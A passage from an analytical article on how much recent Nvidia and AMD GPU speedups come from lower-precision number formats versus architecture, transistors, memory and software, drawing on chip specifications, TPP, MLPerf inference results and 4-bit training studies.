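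The B300's improvement over the B200 shows up only at FP4 without sparsity. Comparing the two chips at FP16 would show no improvement. Nvidia's headline speeds would show none either, because with sparsity both chips reach 18,000 trillion FP4 operations per second.

The result is oddest for INT8, where Rubin's 250 trillion operations per second is slightly less than the Q8000 reached in 2018. By that measure Nvidia has made no progress in eight years, and Dally would have to change the "Int 8 TOPS" label on his chart before adding the B300. Nvidia evidently decided that FP8 had replaced INT8 for AI and stopped devoting much chip area to INT8.

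AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, has made a milder version of the same choice. According to *The AI era is pulling FP64 hardware away from scientific HPC*, a post on a forum for Fortran programmers, AMD's MI355X reaches 78.6 trillion FP64 operations per second, down from 81.7 trillion for its predecessor, the MI300X. The newer chip's gains were in FP8 and FP4.

### Narrow arithmetic takes design work

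Comparing chips at a fixed precision can miss gains from hardware designed for shorter numbers, because it leaves out the speedup from switching to them. The H100's ordinary cores run FP16 at twice their FP32 rate, as halving the number of bits would suggest, but its tensor cores run FP16 about 15 times as fast as its ordinary cores run FP32. Epoch AI cautions that the tensor-core speedup does not come solely from the efficiency of smaller formats, since Nvidia probably optimised the H100 for them.

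Even at a fixed precision, the speedup from one chip to the next can depend on which cores run the code. NVIDIA's preliminary figures put the H100 at 1.5 times the A100's FP16 speed on ordinary cores and 3.2 times on tensor cores. Ordinary cores ran FP16 at four times their FP32 rate on the A100, but only twice on the H100. FP16 code that doesn't multiply matrices would speed up modestly, while neural networks, which can use the tensor cores, would speed up much more.

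Nvidia had to do more than shrink the multipliers to make FP8 useful. The H100's tensor cores accept FP8 inputs but add up the products in FP16 or FP32. Nvidia's Transformer Engine, which is part software and part hardware, chooses FP8 or 16-bit arithmetic for each layer and rescales the numbers when the format changes. The tensor cores also use up to 30 percent less power to deliver numbers to the multipliers, which leaves more of the power limit for arithmetic. Most of this work does not affect an FP32 comparison on ordinary cores.

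Designers can also give one format more than its share of hardware. On the B300, FP4 runs at three times the speed of FP8. (Del Sozzo and colleagues' slightly higher ratio of 3.1 comes from a rounded FP4 figure.) On Rubin, FP8 is 4.4 times as fast as FP16, but FP4 is only twice as fast as FP8. Each of these steps halves the width of the numbers, so width alone can't explain why the gain ranges from two to more than four times.

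Del Sozzo and colleagues left FP8 and FP4 out of their trends because each halving of precision from FP16 usually doubles the speed. They mention the B300's FP4 as an exception, and Rubin looks like a larger one. Rubin is 1.8 times as fast as the B200 at FP16 but 3.9 times as fast at FP8, so an FP16 trend would capture only about 42 percent of the FP8 gain on a logarithmic scale. If Nvidia keeps concentrating its hardware below 16 bits, trends measured at FP16 will understate its progress more with each generation.

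### Formats that older chips lack

Comparing two chips at fixed precision requires a format that both support. When the chips are ten years apart, that is usually a format the older chip's designers cared about. The K20X and the H100, for example, share only FP64 and FP32. The MIT trend assigns older chips an FP16 speed using a rule by which a K20X would also handle FP8 numbers at its FP32 rate of 3.94 trillion operations per second.

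If analysts accept that fallback as the K20X's FP8 speed, the gain between the two chips at FP8 is 500-fold. A lowest-precision comparison, in which each chip uses the narrowest format it supports, also gives 500-fold once sparsity is excluded. The two methods, which are supposed to disagree, are the same calculation for this pair.

A fixed-precision comparison removes the effect of shorter numbers when both chips have multipliers for that format, as the V100 and H100 do for FP16. But if the older chip has to use wider multipliers, part of the gain comes from adding the narrow ones, and the analyst has to decide whether to count that part as precision or as architecture.

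### Four times or sixteen times

The choice of how to count precision can determine whether almost all of the design gain is credited to precision or much of it to architecture. After accounting for transistors and clock speed, a 17.7-fold gain remains. Counting precision in proportion to the reduction in bits leaves a 4.4-fold gain for architecture, while counting it by the square of that reduction leaves 1.1-fold. On a logarithmic scale, precision accounts for 48 percent of the 17.7-fold gain under the first method and 96 percent under the second.

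The H100's specifications support both rules. Its tensor cores are 14.8 times as fast at FP16 as at FP64, close to the 16 that the square law predicts for a quarter of the bits. They are exactly twice as fast at FP8 as at FP16, as the proportional rule predicts. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the large FP64 penalty to low demand, since AI rarely uses FP64 and Nvidia therefore provides little hardware for it. On that explanation, the 14.8 ratio reflects a business decision and not the physics of multiplication. However, the A100's ratio was 16, and two chips this close to the square law suggest that circuit area also contributed.

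A third approach uses circuit area. In the 45 nm list that Dally published, an FP32 multiplier and adder together take up 11,884 square micrometres. Dividing this by the area of a narrower MAC estimates how many of the narrower units would fit in the same space. The narrow MAC's size depends heavily on the adder, so the table gives three versions. The two FP8 versions count the multiplier's area as zero, which makes the effect of precision look as large as possible.

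| Rule for going from 32 bits to 8 | Factor for precision | Left for architecture |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the bits | 4× | 4.4× |
| By the square of the bits | 16× | 1.1× |
| Area of an INT8 MAC with a 32-bit integer adder | 28× | 0.6× |
| Area of an FP8 MAC with its own FP16 adder | up to 8.7× | at least 2.0× |
| Area of an FP8 MAC with its own FP32 adder | up to 2.8× | at least 6.2× |

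Architecture's share of the same 17.7-fold gain now ranges from a factor of 0.6 to more than 6, depending on the adder assumed. The H100's tensor cores support both FP16 and FP32 accumulation, so the last two rows come closest to the real chip, but they include one adder for every multiplier. In a tensor core, several products can share an accumulator. This sharing is a design technique that greatly reduces the hardware needed per operation in narrow formats, but it would save much less if the multipliers were still 32 bits wide.

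If Nvidia had built the H100's tensor cores for true FP32 numbers, the chip might deliver about 250 trillion operations per second, because an FP32 MAC needs about four times the area of an FP16 one and the same silicon delivers 989 trillion FP16 operations per second. That would be 63 times the K20X's speed. Transistors and clock speed explain a factor of 28, which leaves a factor of 2.2 for architecture. The move from FP32 to FP8 then explains the remaining factor of 8 in the H100's overall speedup.

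That estimate is probably the most sensible of these, but it is a guess about a chip that nobody built. It leaves out the wider registers and wiring that FP32 would need. Including them would slow the chip and raise the share of the speedup due to precision. The estimate also assumes that Nvidia would have built matrix units even if each had needed four times the silicon. In any case, the two changes depend on each other, because short numbers save little energy on a chip with the overhead of one instruction per MAC.

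The V100's speedup over the P100 at the same precision makes the square law's estimate of 1.1 for architecture hard to believe. The evidence doesn't single out one of the other values, but it supports a range of roughly 2 to 4.4. The combined gain from precision and architecture is much more certain than the gain from either one.

### The case for discounting short numbers

Del Sozzo and colleagues object to comparisons across precisions because smaller formats have "reduced functionality". An FP4 number can have only eight different magnitudes. Multiplying two of them takes 4 one-bit products, against 121 for two FP16 numbers, but each multiplication counts as one operation on a specification sheet. Taken to the extreme, a processor could use one-bit numbers, which need only a single logic gate to multiply. Its advertised speed would be very high, but it would run most models badly.

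On this view, some of the speedup described by Huang's law comes at the expense of accuracy. The objection applies especially to chips such as the B200, whose advertised speed assumes both FP4 and sparsity, because a developer has to show that a model remains accurate enough with each of these before it is useful.

Holding precision fixed can hide architectural gains because a neural network doesn't need every product to be exact. It only needs the sum of thousands of products to be close enough that the model gives the same answer. If a network classifies photographs equally well in FP8 and FP32, the extra precision doesn't help the user. Neural networks on the K20X used 576 one-bit products per multiplication because the chip offered nothing narrower for them. A later chip that leaves out the unneeded products gives the same result with less work, which is what people normally mean by a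 better design.

The speedup from a lower-precision format should count in full for models whose output stays the same in that format, and not at all for models it breaks. For the models it breaks, buyers have to go by the chip's FP16 speed, whatever speed is advertised. Counting operations doesn't distinguish these cases, and neither does a blanket rule against mixing precisions.

### What Total Processing Performance corrects

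A popular compromise is to count bits. Total Processing Performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's peak speed by the width of the numbers behind it:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit width

US export controls use TPP to help decide which AI chips need a licence, and Epoch AI uses it as a precision-normalised measure of performance when calculating how much computing power a dollar buys. The K20X has a TPP of 126 (3.94 × 32). The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, whether calculated from its FP8 rate (1,979 × 8) or its FP16 rate (989 × 16). This is about 126 times the K20X's TPP, and it is a coincidence that the ratio matches the K20X's TPP.

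A chip that handles twice as many numbers of half the width has the same TPP, which removes the easiest way to inflate a speed. TPP also counts tensor cores, which the FP32 comparison on ordinary cores does not. For the K20X and the H100, TPP gives the same gain as the TF32 row of the first table. Dividing that gain by 28 leaves 4.4, the gain attributed to architecture under the proportional rule.

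TPP adjusts for precision as if halving the number width exactly doubled throughput, so any larger gain is counted as an improvement in the chip. If halving the width shrinks the multipliers enough to fit four times as many, TPP doubles even though only the number format changed. A 126-fold gain in TPP therefore does not fully exclude the effect of lower precision.

A chip's TPP can also depend on the number format. On the B200, TF32, FP16, FP8, INT8 and FP4 all give 36,000, but FP64 gives only about 2,400. On the B300, FP8 gives 36,000 and FP4 gives 54,000. On Rubin, FP16 gives 64,000 and FP8 gives 140,000, so changing the format more than doubles a supposedly neutral measure. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the P100. By Lockwood's figures, the GPU in the GB300 has a TPP of 60,000 at FP4 and 40,000 at FP8, while the plug-in version of the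 P100 scores about 300. The gain is therefore about 200-fold at FP4, which matches Epoch AI's figure, and about 130-fold at FP8.

Nominal bit widths also distort TPP. TF32 counts as 32 bits although its numbers have only 19, and using the true width would lower the H100's TF32-based TPP from 15,800 to 9,400. TPP also doesn't account for memory or software, and Epoch AI warns that real performance per dollar can differ substantially from estimates based on specification sheets.

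More importantly, TPP doesn't measure how useful a chip's operations are. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion FP16 operations per second and a chip that performs only FP4 operations, at 4,000 trillion per second, would both have a TPP of 16,000. The second would be four times as fast for a model that works well in FP4, but useless for one that doesn't.

### Comparing at equal quality

In a fixed-quality comparison, the tester chooses a model and a task, sets a required accuracy, and lets each chip use any number formats that meet it. The speedup is the ratio of the chips' answers per second. The K20X would run the model in FP32, and the H100 would run it in FP8 wherever that does not hurt accuracy and in FP16 elsewhere.

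The mixture sets the result. If a share p of the multiplications can run in FP8 and the rest need FP16, the H100's peak rate in trillions of operations per second is:

rate = 1 ÷ (p ÷ 1,979 + (1 − p) ÷ 989)

With half of the work in FP8, the rate is about 1,320 trillion, or 335 times the K20X's speed. With 80 percent in FP8, it is about 1,650 trillion, or 420 times. The gain can't fall below 250-fold for a model that tolerates FP16, and it can't exceed 500-fold unless the model also tolerates sparsity. These figures hold only if every unit is always busy, but they show that an ordinary FP8 or FP16 model gains neither 17-fold nor 1,000-fold from the hardware's arithmetic.

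This is a fairer test because it applies the same standard to both sides of the argument. It credits Nvidia's FP8 circuits when a model can use them, and applies Del Sozzo and colleagues' discount whenever a short format damages the output. It also handles formats that older chips lack, since the K20X is judged on the best format it has.

The tester still has to decide what counts as equal quality. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* reports Nvidia's claim that its NVFP4 format yields results close to BF16. If the tester accepts "close", the B300 is 50% faster than the B200 at matrix arithmetic, but the two chips tie if the standard is strict enough to require FP8. A small change in the accuracy threshold can therefore decide whether the newer generation shows any gain.

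Memory limits which models can be used to compare the chips. The K20X has 6 gigabytes, enough for about 1.5 billion FP32 weights, whereas the H100's 80 gigabytes can hold almost 80 billion in FP8. A test that runs on both chips has to use a small network, which may leave much of the H100 idle, and it can't measure the benefit of running models too large for the K20X. Part of that benefit comes from shorter numbers, which take up less space per weight.

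The result of a fixed-quality test also depends on research into low-precision models. Researchers spent years finding ways to scale, clip and retrain models so that they would work in eight and then four bits, and the H100's result benefits from that research. The tester can measure part of the contribution from precision by also running the same model on the H100 in FP16. This comparison shows how much faster FP8 is on a chip that already has FP8 circuits, but not how much faster Nvidia could have made the FP16 units with the same silicon.

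## Speedups on real inference workloads

Unlike peak throughput, a fixed-quality test on a real model includes the time arithmetic units spend waiting for data. For language models, the length of this wait depends on which part of a request the GPU is processing.

### Reading the prompt and generating the answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first processes all the tokens in the user's prompt together, a phase called prefill or context. It then generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. NVIDIA describes the context phase as compute-intensive and the generation phase as sensitive to delay.

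A large model's weights don't fit on the processor itself, so the GPU has to fetch them from its main memory. While reading a prompt, it fetches each weight once and uses it for every token. While generating an answer for one user, it has to fetch each weight again for every token and uses it in a single MAC each time.

Take a dense model, meaning one that uses every weight for every token, with 70 billion weights. At 8 bits per weight it takes up 70 gigabytes. The H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes per second from its main memory, so its ceiling for a single sequence of text is:

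3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second

At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 35 gigabytes and the ceiling rises to about 96 tokens per second. Each token needs 70 billion MACs, or 140 billion operations, and the H100's FP8 rate would be enough for about 14,000 tokens per second. Its tensor cores would therefore be idle more than 99 percent of the time, and adding more of them would not speed up the response.

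The H100 can benefit from 4-bit weights without FP4 circuits, because it can fetch them at 4 bits and expand them to a longer format before multiplying. Scale factors bring NVFP4 to 4.5 bits per number, which lowers the ceiling from 96 tokens per second to 85.

When a model reads a prompt, by contrast, arithmetic takes longer than fetching the weights if the prompt is longer than about 300 tokens. A 1,000-token prompt needs 140 trillion operations, which take the H100 at least 0.07 seconds at FP8, while fetching the 8-bit weights takes 0.02 seconds.

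Operators get around the memory bandwidth limit by serving many users in one batch. The GPU fetches a weight once and multiplies it by a number from each user's sequence. By the same arithmetic, a batch of about 300 sequences would keep the H100's tensor cores busy, but the memory rarely has room for that many. Each user's sequence needs its own key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens and which the GPU rereads at every step. With 8-bit weights, the 70-billion-weight model leaves only 10 of the H100's 80 gigabytes for these caches.

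### Twelve years of memory

Memory bandwidth rose 32-fold from the K20X to the B200, while advertised speed rose 5,000-fold. Shorter numbers narrow this gap because more of them fit into each gigabyte. The K20X could fetch 62.5 billion FP32 weights per second, and the B200 can fetch 16 trillion FP4 weights, 256 times as many. For a model small enough to fit on both chips, the maximum speed of generating one sequence therefore rose 256-fold.

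On a logarithmic scale, faster memory accounts for 62.5 percent of that gain and lower-precision numbers for 37.5 percent. Tensor cores and the extra transistors on the GPU's own dies contribute nothing. Manufacturing helped mostly through better memory chips and better ways of attaching them.

Neither Dally's split of the speedup nor the transistor-based one applies to generating a single sequence. Number formats account for almost the same share here as in Dally's 2024 list (41 percent), but only by coincidence. He credits them with a factor of 32 from smaller multipliers, while single-sequence generation gains a factor of 8 from smaller weights.

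Memory has also become a tighter limit. To stay busy, the K20X had to use each number it fetched from memory in about 32 MACs, while the B200 has to use each one in about 310, even without sparsity.

### Two chips at three precisions

Image-recognition networks don't generate tokens one by one, which makes them better for testing arithmetic speed. In *DEEP-GAP*, Palaniappan (2026) ran ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on two low-power Nvidia inference cards, the T4 and its successor, the L4. The number in each network's name is roughly its number of layers. He tested each network on each card at FP32, FP16 and INT8, using the same server and batches of 1 to 512 images. Each measurement covered 100 timed runs after 20 warm-up runs, and he repeated it three times.

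The experiment tests every chip with every number format, so it measures the newer chip's speedup at each precision separately. The table lists the highest speed for each combination, with the batch size that produced it in brackets.

| Network | Format | T4 (images per second) | L4 (images per second) | Gain from the newer chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | FP32 | 1,289 (384) | 3,483 (8) | 2.7× |
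| ResNet-18 | FP16 | 2,569 (512) | 5,923 (16) | 2.3× |
| ResNet-18 | INT8 | 8,837 (512) | 38,932 (32) | 4.4× |
| ResNet-50 | FP32 | 382 (256) | 1,068 (8) | 2.8× |
| ResNet-50 | FP16 | 849 (384) | 1,928 (8) | 2.3× |
| ResNet-50 | INT8 | 5,066 (384) | 13,388 (32) | 2.6× |
| ResNet-101 | FP32 | 226 (256) | 687 (8) | 3.0× |
| ResNet-101 | FP16 | 512 (384) | 1,206 (16) | 2.4× |
| ResNet-101 | INT8 | 3,125 (256) | 8,026 (32) | 2.6× |

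Peak throughput predicts these gains poorly. The L4's peak is 3.7 times the T4's at FP32 and 1.9 times at both FP16 and INT8. In the tests, the L4's speedup was smaller than the peak ratio at FP32 and larger at FP16 and INT8.

Measured speedups from lower-precision formats also differed from the increases in peak rate. The T4's peak rate is eight times as high at FP16 as at FP32, but the networks ran only 2.0 to 2.3 times as fast. The L4's peak rate is four times as high at FP16, but the networks ran only 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast. Going from FP16 to INT8 only doubles the peak rate on both cards, but it made the networks 3.4 to 6.9 times as fast.

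Software probably explains most of that last jump. Palaniappan ran FP32 and FP16 in PyTorch's eager mode, which runs a network one operation at a time. For INT8 he used TensorRT, Nvidia's optimiser, which merges operations and builds a version of the network for each GPU. The INT8 results therefore reflect both better software and lower-precision numbers, and he did not run FP16 in TensorRT, which would have separated the two effects.

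The chip's share of the total gain is easier to measure. ResNet-50 runs 35 times as fast on the L4 at INT8 as on the T4 at FP32. On a logarithmic scale, the newer chip accounts for 29 percent of that gain if its contribution is measured at FP32 and 27 percent if it is measured at INT8. For ResNet-101, the figures are 31 and 26 percent. The choice of format matters little for these two networks, perhaps because both cards have tensor cores to run the shorter formats. It matters more for ResNet-18, where the figures are 29 and 44 percent. The rest of the gain, usually about 70 percent, comes from the number format and TensorRT together.

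The chip's share of the speedup also depends on batch size. The L4 is fastest with batches of 8 to 32 images and slows down with larger ones, possibly because small batches fit in its larger on-chip cache. At a batch size of 512, the L4 is only about 1.7 times as fast as the T4 on ResNet-50 at INT8, based on Palaniappan's approximate latencies, instead of 2.6 times.

The L4 has both a newer manufacturing process and a different design, so the results don't show how much of its advantage came from the process. Palaniappan recorded speed, delay and memory use but not accuracy, so the INT8 runs don't show whether the networks classified images as well as they did at FP32.

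### Benchmarks with an accuracy target

The industry consortium MLCommons (2026) runs MLPerf Inference, a set of benchmarks for which chipmakers and cloud companies submit results on specified models. Submissions may use short number formats if the output stays accurate enough. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, a submission has to reach 99 percent of the FP16 version's accuracy, which is about 82 percent correct answers, according to NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a Chinese-language page of benchmark results.

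A stricter accuracy target slows some models much more than others. In NVIDIA's best results from the September 2025 round, version 5.1, raising the target from 99 to 99.9 percent slowed Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, by less than 1 percent. It slowed DLRMv2, which recommends products and posts, by 44 percent, probably because part of DLRMv2 has to go back to longer numbers to meet the stricter target.

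Llama 2 70B also shows how far batching can raise throughput. At the lower target, Nvidia's best result was 13,015 tokens per second per GPU. A B200 generating one sequence from NVFP4 weights couldn't exceed about 200 tokens per second, so the GPU must have been processing many sequences at once. Even so, generating those tokens takes about 1,800 trillion operations per second, only 12 to 20 percent of the peak FP4 rate, depending on the version of Blackwell. This estimate leaves out the work of reading the prompts.

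DeepSeek-R1 gives the best comparison between GPU generations. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. MLPerf tests it in two scenarios. In the offline scenario, all requests are available from the start. In the server scenario, requests arrive over time, the first token has to appear within 2 seconds, and each user has to receive at least 12.5 tokens per second.

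The table gives tokens per second per GPU for Hopper (the H100's generation), Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra. The H200 is an H100 with larger and faster memory. Nvidia measured the H200's speeds itself, and the consortium did not verify them. The GB200's figure for version 6.0 is a 72-GPU result divided by 72.

| GPU | Offline, v5.1 (September 2025) | Offline, v6.0 (April 2026) | Server, v5.1 | Server, v6.0 |
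|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 (Hopper) | 1,253 | | 556 | |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 4,024 | 6,752 | 2,327 | |
| GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 5,842 | 9,821 | 2,907 | 8,064 |

In version 5.1 the GB200 was 3.2 times as fast as the H200 offline and 4.2 times as fast in the server scenario. Comparing the chips' peak FP8 rates predicts a 2.5-fold gain, which understates the improvement for this model's users. Comparing each chip's peak rate at its shortest format, FP8 for the H200 and FP4 for the GB200, predicts a 5-fold gain, which overstates it.

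The increase in transistor count could account for most of the offline speedup. Blackwell has 2.6 times as many transistors as Hopper, which would explain 82 percent of the 3.2-fold gain on a logarithmic scale and leave a factor of only 1.2 for everything else. This is weak evidence for process shrinkage, however, because most of the extra transistors are on Blackwell's second die. The server result leaves a larger factor of 1.6. Some of that may come from FP4, faster memory, and the links between GPUs, since the Blackwell system joined 72 GPUs and the Hopper system only eight.

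Comparing Blackwell with Blackwell Ultra tests number formats more directly, because the node stayed much the same and the peak rate rose only for FP4, by half. DeepSeek-R1, with most of its weights in NVFP4, ran 1.45 times as fast offline at a fixed accuracy. A real model therefore got nearly all of a gain that doesn't show up in an FP16 comparison. This is the best support for Dally's view that number formats drive gains without a new node, although NVIDIA also lists 1.5 times as much memory and faster attention hardware among the changes.

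The speedup was smaller on other models. The GB300 was 1.26 times as fast per GPU as the GB200 on Llama 3.1 405B and 1.19 times as fast on OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B, calculated from NVIDIA's version 6.0 results. On Qwen3-VL, which reads images as well as text, an eight-GPU B300 server processed 78 samples per second and a B200 server processed 79. Different companies submitted those two results and used different software, which may hide a real difference between the chips.

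AMD reports that its MI355X, running Llama 2 70B at FP4, produced 2.7 times as many tokens per second as the older MI325X at FP8. Because the chip and the number format changed together, the result shows how much a customer would gain by upgrading, but not how much each change contributed.

Longer comparisons have the same problem. AIwire (2025) reports that the median MLPerf score for Llama 2 70B doubled in the year to version 5.0 and the best score rose 3.3-fold, partly because of growing use of FP4. Few models stay in the benchmark long enough for longer comparisons, and five of the eleven data-centre tests in version 6.0 were new or updated. The K20X is older than MLPerf, so no MLPerf result can check the full 1,000-fold or 5,000-fold gain.

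### Faster software on the same chips

The version 5.1 and 6.0 columns of the table compare the same GPUs six months apart. On DeepSeek-R1, the GB300 became 1.68 times as fast offline and 2.77 times as fast in the server scenario. On Llama 3.1 405B, NVIDIA reports speedups of 1.21-fold offline and 1.52-fold in the server scenario. The server speedup on DeepSeek-R1 is larger than the GB300's 1.25-fold speedup over the GB200 when both ran September 2025 software.

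The GB200 also gained 1.68-fold offline. Software sped up both chips equally, so the GB300's lead was 1.45-fold in both rounds, which supports comparing two chips within a round. Comparing chips across rounds can produce a large error. Dividing the GB200's April 2026 speed by the H200's September 2025 speed gives a 5.4-fold gain instead of 3.2-fold, and none of the difference comes from the hardware.

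Some of the improvement came from more efficient software. Nvidia merged kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU, and spread the work of reading prompts more evenly. It also used disaggregated serving, which reads prompts and generates tokens on separate GPUs so operators can set up each group for its own bottleneck. In version 5.1, this technique contributed to an almost 1.5-fold gain per GPU on the interactive Llama 3.1 405B test, which requires faster responses. The Blackwell system with disaggregated serving was more than five times as fast per GPU as a Hopper system without it. If the serving method and the larger 72-GPU system produced all of the 1.5-fold gain, they account for about a quarter of the fivefold difference on a logarithmic scale.

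Multi-token prediction addresses the memory limit directly. When users need fast answers, batches are small, and NVIDIA explains that loading weights then takes most of the time while the arithmetic units, including the tensor cores, are mostly idle. The software uses these idle units to guess up to three further tokens and check them together. In the example of the 70-billion-weight model, four correct tokens from one pass through the weights would raise the H100's ceiling from 48 to about 190 tokens per second. Wrong guesses reduce the gain. Part of the benefit of faster arithmetic therefore depends on software released after the chips.

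First submissions on a new chip are therefore a poor guide to what it can do. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, says its own GB200 results improved substantially in the months after it installed the machines. The best DeepSeek-R1 server result per chip rose 5.7-fold in the year between versions 5.1 and 6.1, according to the consortium's figures given in electrikman.ru's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 впервые протестировали в MLPerf Inference 6.1* (2026), a Russian news report. Software improvements on the GB300 had already produced a 2.77-fold gain by version 6.0, or 59 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor of 2.1 comes from new chips, lower precision and another six months of software work.

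### Rubin and the choice of workload

Nvidia's Rubin first appeared in version 6.1, in September 2026, as a preview, before it was widely available. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports up to 3.7 times the throughput of the GB300. According to electrikman.ru, that figure is for Qwen3-VL, and the figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 2.5 times. The DeepSeek-R1 gain is close to the 2.3-fold rise in peak FP4 speed, but the Qwen3-VL gain is well above it, so memory, software or other parts of the system must have contributed.

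Rubin also uses much more power. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* lists power limits of 2,300 watts for Rubin and 1,400 for the GB300. If both systems ran near those limits, the gain per watt was 1.5- to 2.3-fold.

Some reported gains are much higher. CoreWeave measured ten times as many tokens per megawatt on Rubin as on Blackwell. ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* reports Nvidia's claim that Rubin delivers more than ten times the GB300's throughput per watt on Kimi K3, a large open model, at the same response speed. Those results are preliminary and still need the consortium's confirmation. According to Hardwareluxx, an Nvidia executive has also presented a 67-fold gain in throughput for AI agents, whereas the company had earlier spoken of three times the performance per watt. All of these figures come from Nvidia or from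 companies that sell access to its chips. ServerNews says Nvidia also claims the lead in two independent tests, SemiAnalysis AgentX and Artificial Analysis AgentPerf, but gives no scores.

Much of the spread can come from the response speed the tester requires. Suppose again that a GPU with the H100's memory bandwidth serves the 70-billion-weight model at 8 bits. If every user must get 40 tokens per second, each step can last 25 milliseconds, and the memory can deliver about 84 gigabytes in that time. Reading the weights uses 70 gigabytes, which leaves 14 for the users' caches. Doubling the bandwidth raises the total to about 168 gigabytes and leaves 98 for the caches, enough for seven times as many users.

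If each user needs only 12.5 tokens per second, as in MLPerf's server scenario for DeepSeek-R1, the same doubling in bandwidth supports 2.4 times as many users. At 48 tokens per second, the slower GPU can serve almost no users, so the faster one serves many times as many. This calculation ignores the limits set by arithmetic speed and memory capacity, but it shows how a fair test can find a tenfold gain between chips whose specifications differ by a factor of two or three.

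## How much precision is left to cut, and what that does to forecasts

Nvidia's headline figures went from 32-bit numbers in 2012 to 4-bit numbers in 2024, which is three halvings. Only two more are possible, from four bits to two and from two to one. If each halving doubles a chip's speed, those two would make chips four times as fast, and cutting precision could then give no further speedups.

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that chips will get even that far. They call it implausible, "from both physical and functional perspectives", that bit widths can keep falling. Dally sounds more hopeful. In his November 2024 slides, he forecasts roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency from better sparsity, number representation and data movement together. He gives no date and doesn't divide the gain among the three.

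The two views conflict less than they appear to, partly because Dally is forecasting energy efficiency, while Del Sozzo and colleagues object to extrapolating advertised speeds. If the last two halvings delivered their full factor of four, sparsity and data movement would have to supply only the remaining factor of 2.5. If numbers stay at four bits, they would have to supply nearly all of the tenfold gain, helped by formats such as NVFP4 that use those bits better.

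The physical objection to cutting precision further is that some parts of a chip don't shrink with the numbers. Adders and accumulators stay wide, so Zhao and colleagues' FP4 circuits needed only 14 percent less area than their FP8 ones. Scale factors also take up space, and already bring NVFP4 to 4.5 bits per number. With the same scales, a two-bit format would take 2.5 bits and a one-bit format 1.5, so going from four bits to one would cut storage threefold, not fourfold.

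Cutting precision below four bits may make models less accurate, because a two-bit number can take only four values and a one-bit number only two. Models have only recently begun to work well at four bits.

### What four-bit numbers cost in accuracy

The way to make a 4-bit model that takes the least computation is to train it in a longer format and round its weights afterwards. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta language model with 8 billion weights, and averaged its scores on four tests of knowledge, arithmetic and common sense. The paper's table covers several rounding methods, and the rows here are for the simplest, rounding to the nearest value.

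| Format of the weights | Average score | Share of the FP16 score |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 79.7 | 100% |
| NVFP4 | 77.4 | 98.0% |
| INT4 | 77.1 | 97.7% |
| MXFP4 | 75.4 | 95.6% |

Better rounding raised MXFP4 to 96.8 percent of the original score and left NVFP4 at about 98 percent. No 4-bit version reached 99 percent, the standard MLPerf sets for DeepSeek-R1. Only the weights were in four bits, and also rounding the numbers that flow between layers usually lowers accuracy further.

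Training a model in four bits from the start gives it a chance to adapt to the lower precision. An early way to estimate the remaining loss of quality used scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's quality from its size and the amount of text it trains on. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 method called Quartet that linked rounding errors to both quantities. Errors made while the model computes its output act like a loss of weights, and bias in the corrections that training then applies acts like a loss of training text. On this view a 4-bit model can match a 16-bit one if it is larger or trains for longer, but the extra size reduces the speedup. If a format ran twice as fast but the model needed 10 percent more weights to keep the same quality, the real gain would be about 1.8-fold.

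The evidence since then comes from large training runs. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) compares two versions of a model with 12 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens, one in 4-bit NVFP4 and the other in FP8. The 4-bit model's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed within 1 percent of the FP8 model's for most of the run and ended just over 1.5 percent worse. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 percent against the FP8 model's 62.62. Its coding average was lower, at 56.7 percent against 59.5, a gap the researchers suspect is noise.

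Two techniques made this work. Before rounding, the software mixes each group of 16 numbers with a random transform, which spreads an unusually large value over its neighbours instead of letting it swamp them. It also rounds the training corrections up or down at random. FP4 has no value between 2 and 3, so ordinary rounding would always turn 2.25 into 2. Random rounding turns it into 3 a quarter of the time, so the errors average out over many steps.

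In this run, Nvidia still kept about 16 percent of the linear layers, which do the matrix multiplications, in BF16 instead of FP4. Most of these were at the end of the network. The attention calculations also stayed in longer formats. When the researchers put every linear layer in FP4, training diverged, meaning the model stopped learning and got worse.

A year later, Agrusa and colleagues combined the best parts of several published recipes. After 1 trillion tokens, loss was just under 1.2 percent worse than in BF16 for an 8-billion-weight model and about 0.8 percent worse for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights. Those gaps are 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with Nvidia's 2025 recipe. But the 8-billion-weight model still diverged after about 300 billion tokens when every layer was in four bits. Agrusa and colleagues suspect "a representation failure", which would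 mean that some layers need values FP4 can't express, however well the software rounds.

*Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) claims to have closed the quality gap with BF16 training, even with the coarser MXFP4 format. So the remaining loss in model quality from 4-bit training is small and shrinking, but reaching this point has taken years of research and depends on keeping part of the model in higher-precision numbers.

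That last condition limits what shorter numbers can add. Nvidia's GB300 multiplies matrices six times as fast in NVFP4 as in BF16. If 16 percent of the work stays in BF16, the overall speedup over BF16 is:

speedup = 1 ÷ (0.16 + 0.84 ÷ 6) = 3.3

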